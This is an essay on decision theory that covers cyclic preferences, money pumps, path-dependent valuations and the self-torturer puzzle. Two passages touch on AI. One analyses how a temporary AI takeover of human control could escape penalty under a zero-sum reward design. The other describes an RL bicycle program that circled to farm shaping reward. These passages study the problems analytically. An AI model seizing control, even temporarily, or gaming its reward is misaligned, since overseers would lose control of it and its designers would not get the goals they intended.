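fbacus thinks preferences should range over complete histories. If they do, an agent who contentedly goes from A to B to C and back again likes an unusual kind of history and may have no cyclic preferences. Orthodox decision theory allows such an agent to be rational even if it pays for every round.

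Nostalgebraist doesn't accept that decision theory is about complete histories. If it were, he argues, some of its best-known arguments would be nonsense, including the money pump and the diachronic Dutch book (a series of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss). Both require an agent who makes several decisions with preferences that either stay fixed or change in some specified way. Many people take these arguments seriously, so either decision theorists study something other than complete histories, or they are confused about what they study.

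He also complains that we could learn very little about real choices from the theory. If "A" stands for an entire history, the letter doesn't show what happens in that history. A person's wishes could change senselessly from moment to moment, and we couldn't tell from the letters. We would be left with a set with a relation on it, and perhaps an argument about whether the relation ought to be transitive. He calls this "dull, trivial, and unmotivated mathematics".

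A contributor answering *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar doubt, pointing out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework has no past or future, only preferences between options. To extend it to a series of decisions, we would have to treat every possible course of the agent's whole future as an outcome, and nobody can know how her actions will affect all of it. Another contributor points out that someone who cares about trajectories is also trying to achieve things in the world, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but that money-pump arguments then have much less interesting conclusions.

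Fbacus replies that a theory of histories can handle a series of decisions, because each choice affects which history comes about. A money pump will still work if the agent's choices in the series don't themselves make a history better or worse for her, as when someone trades tickets for the shirt he will wear next Monday. Fbacus thinks this condition is "pretty safe in the case of humans".

He seems to be right about the theory. His condition is also weaker than general indifference to how things come about, since a man may love long walks and still not care how often he has exchanged a ticket. But the condition is much more plausible for trades in tickets, vouchers and employment contracts than for flights, or for a collector who enjoys swapping stamps. We can't tell these cases apart if we only label the options A, B and C, so we have to find out what the agent wants. Nostalgebraist's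 complaint still has some force, because someone caught in a money pump could always claim afterwards that she had enjoyed the trading.

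## When is going round in a circle worth the price?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before it arrives, he accepts a free swap to onion, and then another back to mushroom. He gets the slice he would have had anyway and is a penny poorer. Yudkowsky calls this a "dominated strategy", because the diner would have done strictly better by sticking with mushroom.

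In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes retells the story with a penny charged for every swap and points out that it depends on the diner caring which pizza he ends up eating. If he doesn't care about pizza but loves making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he makes the same swaps and pays the same pennies, but he is "buying cheap entertainment".

For anyone who doubts that a penny matters, Yudkowsky says in a footnote that it can stand for the time it takes to move the slices around, which the diner could have used to get something else he wants. He also borrows an example from Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. But someone who likes riding in taxis isn't simply wasting that time. Even if the driver charges nothing, she gives up whatever else she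 could have done with the time, and the ride may or may not be worth that.

### Putting a value on each move

To compare the pleasure with the price, we can give each move a number. Let r(s, t) be what the agent gets from moving from state s to state t, including any pleasure in the journey or the arrival. Staying put has the value 0. Let v(s) be the worth of ending up in s. A trajectory that passes through s₀, s₁, …, sₙ then has the value

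V = r(s₀, s₁) + r(s₁, s₂) + … + r(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) + v(sₙ),

minus any fares. For Byrnes's diner, v is the same for every pizza and r is positive for every swap. For Yudkowsky's diner, r is zero for every swap, and no choice of v can represent his preferences, because they form a circle.

Suppose a traveller likes places A, B and C equally, so that v is 0 for all three. She values the move from A to B at 3, from B to C at 1, and from C to A at 2. Like the traveller between Chicago, New York and San Francisco, she makes three comparisons between moving on and staying put, which involve six different trajectories. She ranks the moves by these values, and the three stays tie for last place. This ranking is transitive and complete, so her preferences look cyclic only if we leave out where each move starts.

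### What a round trip costs and what it brings

Suppose that each move costs a fare f, in the same units as the pleasure. A round trip from A through B and C brings the traveller back to where she started, so it is worth

3 + 1 + 2 − 3f = 6 − 3f.

This is positive as long as f is below 2. Suppose also that each reverse move is worth the negative of the forward one, so that going from B to A is worth −3. She might feel this way about a coastal path that has the sun behind her one way and in her eyes the other. The round trip in reverse is then worth −6 − 3f, and she would refuse it even if it were free.

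If she has to be home by evening, she need only compare the round trip with staying in. If she can stop along the way, she has more to consider:

| Fare per move | Stay at A | Stop at B | Stop at C | Return to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

At a fare of 1.7, the round trip is better than staying at home, but a one-way trip to B is better still, because the move from B to C costs 1.7 and gives her only 1. At a fare of 2.5, the round trip would leave her worse off than staying at home, but she would still pay for the first move.

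She has a reason to continue past B at a fare of 1.7 if she has time for a second lap. The next three moves bring her −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, so she accepts the first loss because she will have gained 0.9 by the time she is back at B. The professor in the money pump, by contrast, likes every swap but ends the lap worse off.

If the fare is 1 and nothing else limits her, the traveller should never stop. Each lap brings her 3, so one more would always be better, and no number of laps is best. This is a defect in the model rather than in the traveller, because real people run out of money or time, or get bored.

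Suppose she has 20 units of money. She can spare 12, but she needs the other 8 for food, and each of those is worth four times as much to her as a spare one. She spends the spare 12 on four laps, which give her 24 in pleasure. She then stops, because even her favourite move, from A to B, would now give her 3 in pleasure and use up money worth 4 to her.

A time limit can change where she stops as well as when. At a fare of 1.7 with time for three moves, she does best to go to B and stay there. With time for four, she should go all the way round and then on to B, for a total of 2.2. When there is no fixed end, theorists often give later rewards less weight, for example by multiplying the value of each successive move by a further 0.9. At a fare of 1, her moves are worth 2, 0 and 1 before this weighting, and an endless tour is worth (2 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.729), or about 10.4.

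Her enjoyment may also fade. If each lap gives her half as much pleasure as the last, the three moves of her second lap are worth 1.5, 0.5 and 1. At a fare of 1 per move, she should go round once, continue to B and stay there. The value of moving from A to B now depends on how often she has done it, so a single number can't represent it. But she can still assign a value to each whole trajectory and rank the trajectories transitively.

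The model puts no limit on how much someone can enjoy a move, but some claims about enjoyment are hard to believe. Yudkowsky discusses people whose choices between gambles don't fit expected utility theory, and who might defend them by saying that they value the feeling of certainty. He objects that a feeling that lasts a minute would have to matter more to them than the millions of dollars or the human lives at stake, though he doesn't think it mathematically improper to value what we feel while deciding. He could believe that the feeling mattered more to someone buying a stuffed animal. Similarly, we can easily believe that a diner gets a penny's worth of fun out of a running waiter, but a professor who said that each change of contract gave him $20 worth of pleasure would need to say more to convince us.

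### When the moves only lead somewhere better

We can attach numbers to moves even for someone who doesn't care about moving. Suppose a man gains 5 whenever he moves from a damp flat to a dry one, and loses 5 whenever he moves back. He only wants a dry flat, so we could instead score the damp flat 0 and the dry one 5, and find the number for each move by subtracting the score of the flat he leaves from the score of the flat he enters.

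There is an exact condition for when this is possible. Assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, perhaps in several moves. Then there is a score φ for states such that

r(s, t) = φ(t) − φ(s) for every move

if and only if the values of the moves sum to zero round every closed loop.

One direction is easy. If each move is worth the difference between two scores, then round the loop from A to B to C and back the total is

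[φ(B) − φ(A)] + [φ(C) − φ(B)] + [φ(A) − φ(C)] = 0.

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same happens in a loop of any length.

For the other direction, suppose that every loop sums to zero. Choose any state as home and give it the score 0. Give every other state s a score equal to the total value of the moves on some route from home to s. This works only if all routes to s have the same total, so take two of them, P and Q, and any route R from s back home. P followed by R and Q followed by R are both closed loops, so P and Q each have a total equal to minus the total for R. Adding a move from s to t to a route to s gives a route to t, so φ(t) = φ(s) + r(s, t), as required.

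The condition implies that a reverse move is worth the negative of the forward move, because going from s to t and straight back is also a closed loop. The proof doesn't assume this separately.

When such a score exists, a trajectory from s₀ to sₙ is worth v(sₙ) + φ(sₙ) − φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so its ranking of the trajectories open to it depends only on where they end, which is state-only valuation. A round trip then adds no value, as for the agent on the free circle in *a confusion about preference orderings*, so it isn't worth any fare. If some loop does not sum to zero, going round it and staying put have the same end state but different values, so state-only valuation fails.

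A round trip is worth paying for only if the values of its moves add up to more than zero. A man who hates travelling may value every move at −1. His loops don't sum to zero, so he cares about more than end states, but he would turn down a round trip even if it were free.

The condition also bears on the question behind Byrnes's diner example, which was whether a powerful AI must care only about future states. He sketched an AI that would judge its plans both by how many paperclips they eventually produce and by whether humans remain in control. He stressed that remaining in control differs from ending up in control, since an AI could take control away from people now and give it back much later. Suppose we tried to express this second aim through the values of moves. If the AI lost 10 by taking control and gained 10 by returning it, the loop would sum to zero, and the values would not count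 against a temporary takeover. For them to do so, the AI would have to gain less by returning control than it lost by taking it.

Designers of learning programs face a similar problem when they add extra rewards to speed up learning. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) restates a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Suppose each state has a score. An extra reward for each move is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, whatever moves are possible, if and only if it equals the new state's score minus the old state's. If later rewards count for less, the designer must multiply the new state's score by the same discount factor before subtracting. Going round a loop then earns the same extra reward as staying put for the same number of steps.

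*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a program trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The program received extra reward for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly. This is worthwhile only if the rewards round the loop add up to more than zero, for instance because the program gains by approaching the goal and loses nothing by riding away from it. Given its rewards, the program was right to keep circling, even though its designers wanted it to reach the goal.

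### Separating the places from the circling

The traveller's three moves are worth 3, 1 and 2. Because these values sum to 6 rather than 0, scores for the places can account for only part of them. To find out how much, we choose scores for A, B and C whose differences are as close as possible to the values of the moves, usually by minimising the sum of the squares of what is left over.

Whatever scores we choose, their differences cancel round the loop, so the three leftovers must still sum to 6. Three numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so each leftover should be 2. This leaves 1 for the move from A to B, −1 for B to C, and 0 for C to A. Scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C give these differences.

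| Move | Total value | State part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B to C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C to A | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Although v is the same for all three places, the traveller feels a mild pull towards B and gets a pleasure of 2 from every move in the right direction. Without that pleasure, she would pay to go to B and stay there. With it, she gains 6 from every lap, because each of the three moves gives her 2 and the effect of the pull towards B cancels out over a full lap.

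Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed this split for a different purpose: ranking things such as films and websites from many comparisons between pairs. The state part ranks the items by giving each one a score. The circular part shows how far the comparisons are from fitting any ranking. If it is large, they argue, no reasonable ranking of all the items may exist. They add that the circular part needn't come from errors, since even one person who judges by several criteria can produce it. The coffee drinker and Schumm's ornaments are examples.

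They also compare the zero-sum condition with barter. Suppose one apple buys two pears, one pear buys three plums, and one plum buys a quarter of an apple. Trading round this circle turns one apple into one and a half. If every good trades directly for every other and no circle of three trades makes a profit or a loss, each good has a single price from which all the exchange rates follow. Exchange rates multiply while the values of moves add, but taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the price of a good corresponds to the score of a state.

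In such a complete market we only need to check loops of three. The same is true of moves if the agent can go directly between any two states and reversing a move negates its value. For example, the loop from A to B to C to D and back to A combines the triangles A, B, C and A, C, D, because the moves between A and C cancel out. If some direct moves are missing, we have to check longer loops too. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items in which every triangle sums to zero but the loop through all six does not.

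A loop can also have a positive total when the preferences don't even appear to form a circle. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, add a cycle to an ordinary ranking of three items. With equal weights, the first item beats the second by 2, the second beats the third by 2, and the first beats the third by 1. These preferences are transitive, but the amounts don't add up, since two steps of 2 should put the first item 4 ahead of the third. The preferences appear cyclic only when the weight on the ranking falls below half the weight on the cycle.

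The same numbers could describe a girl with a toboggan. Sliding from the top of the hill to a halfway hut is worth 2 to her, sliding from the hut to the bottom is worth another 2, and walking back to the top is worth −1. At the bottom, she would stay rather than climb if she couldn't slide down again afterwards, so her choices between single moves don't form a circle. But a full lap is worth 3, so she will keep doing laps all afternoon.

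Both of these methods assume that reversing a comparison reverses its sign. This is natural for films, where if one is two stars better than another, the other is two stars worse, but less natural for journeys. Someone who loves flying may value the flight from Chicago to New York at 1 and the flight back at 1 as well. To handle her case, we first subtract the average of the two directions, which is the value she gets whichever way she travels. Any remainder changes sign with the direction, so we can split it into a state part and a circular part as before. For this traveller the remainder is zero. She has no favourite city or direction, and she would pay for a return trip as readily as for a tour of all three cities.

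### Selling the whole trip at once

These calculations can't distinguish between the two diners. Yudkowsky's diner might pay up to 3 cents to replace mushroom with pineapple, 1 cent to replace pineapple with onion, and 2 cents to get mushroom back. Byrnes's diner might pay the same amounts to see the waiter make the same three trips. Splitting these prices into a state part and a circular part gives the same result for both diners, but the circular part measures how badly the diner's preferences fit any ranking of pizzas if he is Yudkowsky's, and how much he enjoys watching the trips if he is Byrnes's.

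We can tell the two diners apart by selling the three swaps as a package. Suppose the waiter offers to bring pineapple, then onion, then mushroom again, for 3 cents in total, and promises to make no more offers whatever the answer is. Byrnes's diner buys the package because he values the three trips to the kitchen at 6 cents altogether. Yudkowsky's diner refuses because he would end up with the same mushroom slice and 3 cents less.

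Anyone who fits the model has to choose as Byrnes's diner does. Suppose that at each of the three states an agent would rather pay the fare and move than stay, even if no more moves followed. Then

r(A, B) + v(B) − f > v(A),

r(B, C) + v(C) − f > v(B),

r(C, A) + v(A) − f > v(C).

If we add the three inequalities, the values of the end states cancel and we are left with

r(A, B) + r(B, C) + r(C, A) − 3f > 0.

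The left-hand side is the agent's total gain from the trip, so the agent should buy all three steps as a package. An agent that willingly pays for each step but refuses to pay the same total for all three together can't have values of this kind.

The result also holds if the values of moves can't simply be added up, for example because the traveller's enjoyment fades or because a move is better after some moves than after others. Counting the fares and everything she has already done at each step, she may still prefer going to B over staying at A, going on to C over stopping at B, and going home over stopping at C. If she does, and her ranking of trajectories is transitive, she prefers the whole round trip to staying at A. Describing his options as trajectories doesn't help Yudkowsky's diner. He prefers each longer trajectory to the one before, but prefers never having started to the longest,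 so his preferences are still cyclic.

The most that someone will pay for the package is therefore more informative than a yes or no. Byrnes's diner would pay 6 cents, the total for the loop. Yudkowsky's would pay nothing, although his prices for the separate swaps also add up to 6 cents. Many people may fall in between. Suppose the professor enjoys negotiating and would pay $5 for the pleasure of each swap, but pays $20 each time because he also has cyclic preferences between the contracts. He would buy the three swaps together for up to $15. He pays $60 in total, so $15 buys him something he wants and the other $45 is a loss.

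The package must include the actual moves. If the waiter takes the 3 cents and leaves the mushroom slice on the table, Byrnes's diner has no reason to pay. Refusing the package must also end the dealing. In the upfront money pump, the professor pays to keep contract A because he expects to accept a later offer if he doesn't, so his payment doesn't show that he values anything he gets for it. The package may also leave out what a person would be paying for. Someone who likes to wander round a city, deciding as she goes, may turn down a guided tour of the same streets because the guide makes the decisions. But she can ask herself whether she would pay for an afternoon of wandering that ended where it began, and she can answer even if her behaviour would leave an observer unsure why she pays.

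If the values and fares are fixed, whether a lap is worth its fares also shouldn't depend on where it starts. The traveller's lap is worth 6 from A (3 + 1 + 2), from B (1 + 2 + 3) and from C (2 + 3 + 1). Someone who enjoys working up an appetite, eating well and getting hungry again can approve of the whole cycle before and after dinner. But a person may also approve of every step in a cycle without ever approving of the whole. A man who keeps leaving one relationship for another may feel each time that he is moving towards something better, but he would be appalled if someone offered him the next ten years of this as a package, with the expense and distress it will in fact bring him.

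## Which cycles does valuing the journey not excuse?

In the comments on *a confusion about preference orderings*, fbacus gives an example to show that a money pump can work on someone whose preferences are about whole histories. A man holds a ticket to wear a red shirt next Monday. For that Monday he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He swaps the red ticket for a yellow one and the yellow ticket for a green one, then pays a dollar to swap the green ticket for a red one. On Monday he will wear the same shirt he would have worn without trading, and he will have a dollar less.

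Fbacus stipulates that the man cares only about which colour he wears on which day and about having more money. Holding three different tickets along the way is therefore no better for him than keeping the first, so he can't say that he spent the dollar on swaps he enjoyed. Unlike Byrnes's diner, who likes to see the waiter run, he would refuse to buy the three swaps as a package.

If he knows which offers are coming, he will accept yellow and stop there, as the professor stopped at contract C. But he is still vulnerable to the upfront pump. If the ticket seller asks for a dollar to let him keep red, and would otherwise offer him green and then yellow, he pays for the same reason the professor did.

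The vouchers that another commenter describes remove a further excuse because they pay out on a fixed date, after the trading is over. Mr. S. could say that he enjoyed his week as an assistant professor before he moved on to the next contract, but a voucher holder has nothing to enjoy between trades.

The same commenter points out that people can lose money in this way without cyclic preferences. Suppose a woman prefers C to B and B to A. She may give up a voucher for B to get one for A if she thinks A will be easier to exchange for C. If she is persistently wrong about which vouchers are easy to exchange, a trader can profit from her repeatedly. Her losses come from bad forecasts. We can blame the shirt owner's losses on his preferences only because he knows the whole series of offers in advance.

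### Cycles among round trips

Valuing the journey doesn't protect someone from exploitation if their preferences between journeys are themselves cyclic. Fbacus suggests that we could exploit even an agent that likes paying to go round in a circle, by letting it choose now whether to go round during some later period. This works only if the agent's preferences about those later trips are cyclic.

Suppose a woman loves circular rail tours and will take one in August. She can go round the coast, the lakes or the mountains, and each tour begins and ends at her own front door. She ranks them on three criteria:

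| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Coast | Lakes | Mountains |
| Food | Lakes | Mountains | Coast |
| Trains | Mountains | Coast | Lakes |

Suppose a traveller prefers whichever of two tours is better on at least two of three criteria: scenery, food and trains. She prefers the coast to the lakes for its scenery and trains, the lakes to the mountains for their scenery and food, and the mountains to the coast for their food and trains. If she holds a ticket for the coast, a travel agent can swap it for the mountains, then for the lakes, and then charge her to swap back to the coast.

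All three tours have the same end state, so her preferences are entirely about trajectories. Her pleasure in travelling explains why she pays for a tour, but not why she pays the travel agent's fee, which doesn't buy her any more travelling. We also couldn't represent her preferences by giving each train ride a value, because each tour would then have a single total, and ranking tours by their totals can't produce a cycle.

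She might reply that she enjoys swapping tickets too. Then the travel agent could sell her vouchers for afternoons of swapping tickets, and see whether her preferences between those afternoons are cyclic. The agent needs only one level at which her preferences are cyclic and she wants the tickets only for what they will bring her. Someone who just likes going round in circles may have no such level, because she can rank her tours and her afternoons from best to worst.

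As Gustafsson notes, Kenneth May gave an example in 1954 of a person who chooses whichever option is better on at least two of three criteria. This person's preferences can form the same kind of cycle that Condorcet found in voting in 1785. If a third of the voters rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Someone who prefers whatever most voters prefer will then have cyclic preferences, even though no voter's ranking contains a cycle.

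Counting the criteria on which one tour beats another ignores how much better it is on each. If the woman gave each tour a mark out of ten for scenery, food and trains and added up the marks, her preferences couldn't form a cycle. But she would have to say how many marks for food are worth one mark for scenery, and she may have no idea. Counting is natural for someone who can rank the tours on each criterion but can't weigh the criteria against each other, so her cycle need not come from carelessness.

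Someone can have cyclic preferences over dice without any conflict between criteria. Gustafsson mentions a person who prefers one die to another if it is more likely to roll the higher number. Let die A have the faces 2, 4 and 9, die B the faces 1, 6 and 8, and die C the faces 3, 5 and 7, each number appearing twice. On average, A beats B in five rolls out of nine, and B beats C and C beats A equally often. All three have an average roll of 5, so someone who wins a dollar for every point would be indifferent between them. The person who wants the higher number also stops having cyclic preferences once she knows which die her opponent will use, because she can then rank the others by their chance of beating it.

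### Choosing from all three at once

If the man found all three shirts in his wardrobe on Monday morning, he would prefer another shirt to whichever one he took, like the coffee drinker with her three cups. Gordon Tullock made this argument against cyclic preferences in 1964, and Gustafsson defended a version of it in 2013. The argument involves no trades, so the man gains nothing by planning ahead or refusing to deal with the ticket seller. He also makes only one choice, so there is no process of moving for him to value.

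Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, compares this with David Lewis's remark about Dutch books, the bets that exploit people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Lewis said that dishonest bookmakers are rare and easy to avoid. He thought the trouble was that their victims have two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. On Gustafsson's argument, the ticket seller likewise only reveals a fault that the man has whether or not he meets her.

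But Levy doesn't think the wardrobe reveals it either. The man's three preferences are between pairs of shirts, and they need not determine what he prefers when all three are available. Gustafsson had considered a similar objection and answered that we can suppose the man has to take a shirt, and that whichever he takes, he will prefer another. Levy replies that making him take a shirt doesn't settle what he prefers. If he takes yellow from the full wardrobe, he could have done better only if he still prefers green to yellow when red is also there.

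According to Levy, Gustafsson's argument relies on the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, someone who ever picks one thing over another may never pick the second when the first is available. The man breaks the rule if he takes yellow from the full wardrobe, because he would take green over yellow if those were the only options. Levy finds the rule dubious, since adding an option can change what it means to choose one of the others. He claims only that the one-time choice fails to show that the man is irrational, not that the man is rational.

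This is a fair criticism of the step from pairs to threes, but it helps the man only if the red shirt changes how he sees the other two. Levy accepts that, for some options, a person must treat "C rather than A" and "C rather than B" as equivalent, because nothing she may care about distinguishes them, but he still allows her to regard "C rather than A or B" differently. It is hard to see why two shirts left in the wardrobe should matter if one doesn't.

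One could also object that a rational person may sometimes face a dilemma in which every option is wrong. Someone who has innocently made two promises and can keep only one may be in that position, and we wouldn't conclude that her preferences are irrational. But her circumstances create her difficulty. The man could wear any of three perfectly good shirts, so his difficulty comes entirely from his preferences.

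A more serious worry is that the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational will presumably also think that a person who has them can sometimes rationally choose one option while preferring another. If so, having to do this at the wardrobe is no further reason to call her irrational. The money pump instead starts from a premise that even a defender of cycles may accept, that it is foolish to pay for what one could have kept for free.

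Gustafsson mentions a different conflict, which he credits to Peter Fishburn and which requires only a comparison between two lotteries. Suppose a die decides which shirt the man wears:

| Roll | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Red | Yellow, minus 2 cents |
| 3 or 4 | Yellow | Green, minus 2 cents |
| 5 or 6 | Green | Red, minus 2 cents |

If 2 cents is too little to change any of his preferences, the man prefers the result of the second lottery whatever the die shows. But both lotteries give him a one-in-three chance of each colour, and the second costs him 2 cents more. So he should prefer the second lottery if he compares the results roll by roll, but the first if he compares his chances of each result.

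Levy's objection doesn't apply here, because the man never has to choose among three shirts. To keep his cyclic preferences, he has to reject one of the two ways of comparing lotteries. He can hardly deny that having the same chances and less money is worse, so he would have to say that one lottery can be worse than another even though he would prefer the first one's result on every roll.

### Rules for choosing from a cycle

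A defender of cyclic preferences needs a rule for choosing when, for every option, the agent prefers some other option. In a money pump, the rule should permit any option in the cycle but exclude paying for what one already had. One of Thomas Schwartz's rules fails to exclude this. It permits every option in the smallest group such that the agent prefers nothing outside the group to anything in it. The shirt owner prefers red to red minus a dollar, red minus a dollar to green, green to yellow, and yellow to red. These preferences form a cycle, so the smallest such group contains all four options, and the rule permits him to pay a dollar for the red shirt he already had.

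The uncovered-choice rule, which permitted the coffee drinker any of her three cups, does better. It excludes red minus a dollar, because red beats that option and everything that option beats. But an agent who applies the rule afresh at each offer can still end up paying, as we saw with the standard pump.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, therefore suggests applying the rule to a whole series of choices. A rational agent would never foreseeably end up with an option that the rule would have excluded at the start. In fbacus's example, the man may finish with a red, yellow or green ticket. But once he has swapped his way to green, he must keep it rather than pay a dollar to get red back, even though he prefers red minus a dollar.

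Thoma argues that this is no stranger than what the rule demands at the wardrobe, where he has to take a shirt even though he prefers another. But he can't avoid that at the wardrobe. When he holds the green ticket and the seller offers him red for a dollar, he has only two options, and he prefers one of them. To refuse, he has to base his choice on the fact that he could once have kept red for free, which violates separability.

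*Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends cyclic agents differently, with a policy called self-regulation. As Gustafsson explains it, an agent should, if she can, avoid any choice that might lead, by steps she may rationally take, to a result she wouldn't have picked from all the options available at the start. In the upfront pump, the man wouldn't have picked red minus a dollar, so he refuses to pay the dollar. He can then take the green ticket, which the uncovered-choice rule permits, and the seller gets nothing.

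Gustafsson objects that self-regulation doesn't answer the reasoning behind the upfront pump, according to which the man ought to pay the dollar. Ahmed replies that even if this reasoning shows the man to be irrational, he has still kept his dollar. Gustafsson considers this beside the point because the question is whether the man's preferences are rational. Ahmed also argues that an agent who knows what she would do later should still choose something she would have picked from all the options available at the start. Gustafsson answers that this merely restates self-regulation, so it can't be a reason to accept it.

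He also describes a pump that works on agents who regulate themselves. Suppose the man already holds the first of the two lotteries, in which the die gives him a red, yellow or green shirt. Before the roll, the seller asks him for 1 cent to leave him alone. If he declines, she will wait for the result and then offer to swap his shirt for one in the colour he prefers to it, for 2 cents. He will accept whichever colour he has rolled. So he has an equal chance of ending up with each colour whether or not he pays the seller to leave him alone, but he loses only 1 cent if he pays and is certain to lose 2 cents if he declines.

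He pays, although he could have kept the original lottery for free by refusing both offers. Self-regulation doesn't stop him, because it forbids a bad result only if he can avoid it. Given what he will do after the roll, both of his present options lead to something worse than the lottery he started with. He could avoid this by refusing the swap after the roll, as Thoma proposes, but then he would again be refusing something he prefers.

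The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* (2023) Thoma discusses, also thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational and that people who have them must sometimes act against them. She proposes that it is irrational to end up, after one or more choices, with something that is worse than an alternative in one respect and otherwise identical. This explains why the man shouldn't pay for his red ticket. But taken literally, her proposal also implies that anyone who faces Gustafsson's endless series of improving offers will act irrationally, which his own, narrower principle does not imply.

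Thoma doubts that preferences between whole options should be treated as final. People usually begin with attitudes to particular features, such as pain, money or scenery, and only then form a preference between the options. They can make mistakes when they combine these attitudes, so someone may prefer an option that is worse by her own standards. The woman with the rail tours has orderly views about scenery, food and trains. If she has made a mistake, it is in how she combines these views, and enjoying the journey won't correct it.

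### Differences too small to notice

The coffee drinker's cycle arises because she can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar but can taste a difference of two. Her preferences don't depend on moving from cup to cup, since she would have the same ones if she ordered a single coffee from a menu. Gustafsson based the example on one by Michael Dummett, and Duncan Luce had used cups of coffee with varying amounts of sugar in 1956.

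But she can tell one lump from two indirectly, by comparing each with three. A cup with three lumps tastes different from a cup with one but not from a cup with two. Gustafsson uses this to show that one lump and two are not the same to her, but it needn't change what she prefers. If she cares only about how the coffee tastes as she drinks it, an indirect difference gives her no reason to put up with the extra sugar.

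In 1990 Warren Quinn published a version in which the small differences add up to a disaster. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman 2012) describes a person who wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. At the lowest setting she feels nothing. She receives $100,000 each time she raises the setting by one step, and she can't feel any difference between adjacent settings. She can never turn the device down, and she will wear it for life, or at least for a very long time.

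She prefers more money and less pain, and none of her other preferences are relevant. So at every step she seems to have a reason to take the money. But at the highest settings she is in unbearable pain, and she would return all the money, and pay extra, to be back at the start. White (2017) numbers the settings from 0 to 1,000, so at Tenenbaum and Raffman's rate she would have $100 million at the top. She prefers each setting to the one before it, but she prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

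Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy deny that neighbouring settings are the same to her. Suppose that before she begins, she tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. She might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. Some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, because she describes the lowest and highest settings quite differently. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that she should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and that at some point the extra money will no longer make up for the extra pain.

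Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about what she feels now, and that how she would describe a setting at other times doesn't create a difference in what she feels now. This seems less convincing for a device she will wear for years. If her descriptions are accurate, the extra 0.3% means about one more day of moderate pain every year. She may happily accept that for $100,000, but she can't treat it as nothing when she is about to make hundreds of similar trades.

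In their second reply, they imagine that each cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and has the same small chance of causing cancer, however many she has already smoked. She may think that the next cigarette is always worth the risk but that a lifetime of smoking is not. She faces the same trade-off every time, so she isn't overlooking a point at which the next cigarette stops being worth it.

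Expected utility theory still finds a conflict in her preferences. Let each cigarette give a pleasure of b and have a chance p of causing a harm of H. If each cigarette is worth smoking, then b > pH. The chance that N cigarettes cause cancer is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than Np. So

Nb > NpH ≥ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]H,

and the whole lifetime of smoking must be worth it too. For example, let b be 1, p be one in 10,000 and N be 20,000. The chance of cancer is then about 86%, and she will regret the whole 20,000 only if H is more than about 23,000. But with a harm that large, each cigarette has an expected cost of at least 2.3, more than twice the pleasure it gives. The calculation shows that no fixed values of b and H fit both of her preferences. It doesn't show which of them she should give up, and both seem quite ordinary.

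Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the self-torturer's preferences seem puzzling because we judge her choices one at a time. They say she has a vague project, meaning one that she doesn't complete at any definite moment. Their central example is writing a book, which has no exact standard for being good enough and no exact day by which the author must finish. The self-torturer's goal of a life without serious pain is similar. No single turn of the dial defeats that goal, but turning the dial every time will. If she wants such a life, she has to take the means to it, so she must stop somewhere, although she doesn't have to stop at any particular setting.

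Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that this may be only the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. If her case has the same form, it gives us no more reason to revise the theory of rational choice than the heap does. Tenenbaum and Raffman argued that her case is different, but Elson thinks their argument fails. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether her goal is vague at all. Avoiding pain is a matter of degree, so each small increase in pain can count against her goal a little, without any vague threshold for her to cross.

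According to White, the most common solution is for her to decide in advance where to stop and then keep to her plan. This requires an account of which plans are reasonable and why she shouldn't abandon hers when she is offered the next $100,000. White finds this approach incomplete, as well as Tenenbaum and Raffman's.

In Andreou's answer, the self-torturer places a setting in a category such as "good" or "terrible" without comparing it with other settings. She shouldn't end up in a worse category than one she could have reached, even though no single step clearly takes her from one category to the next. Thoma thinks the uncovered-choice rule, applied to the whole series, can give the same result using only her preferences.

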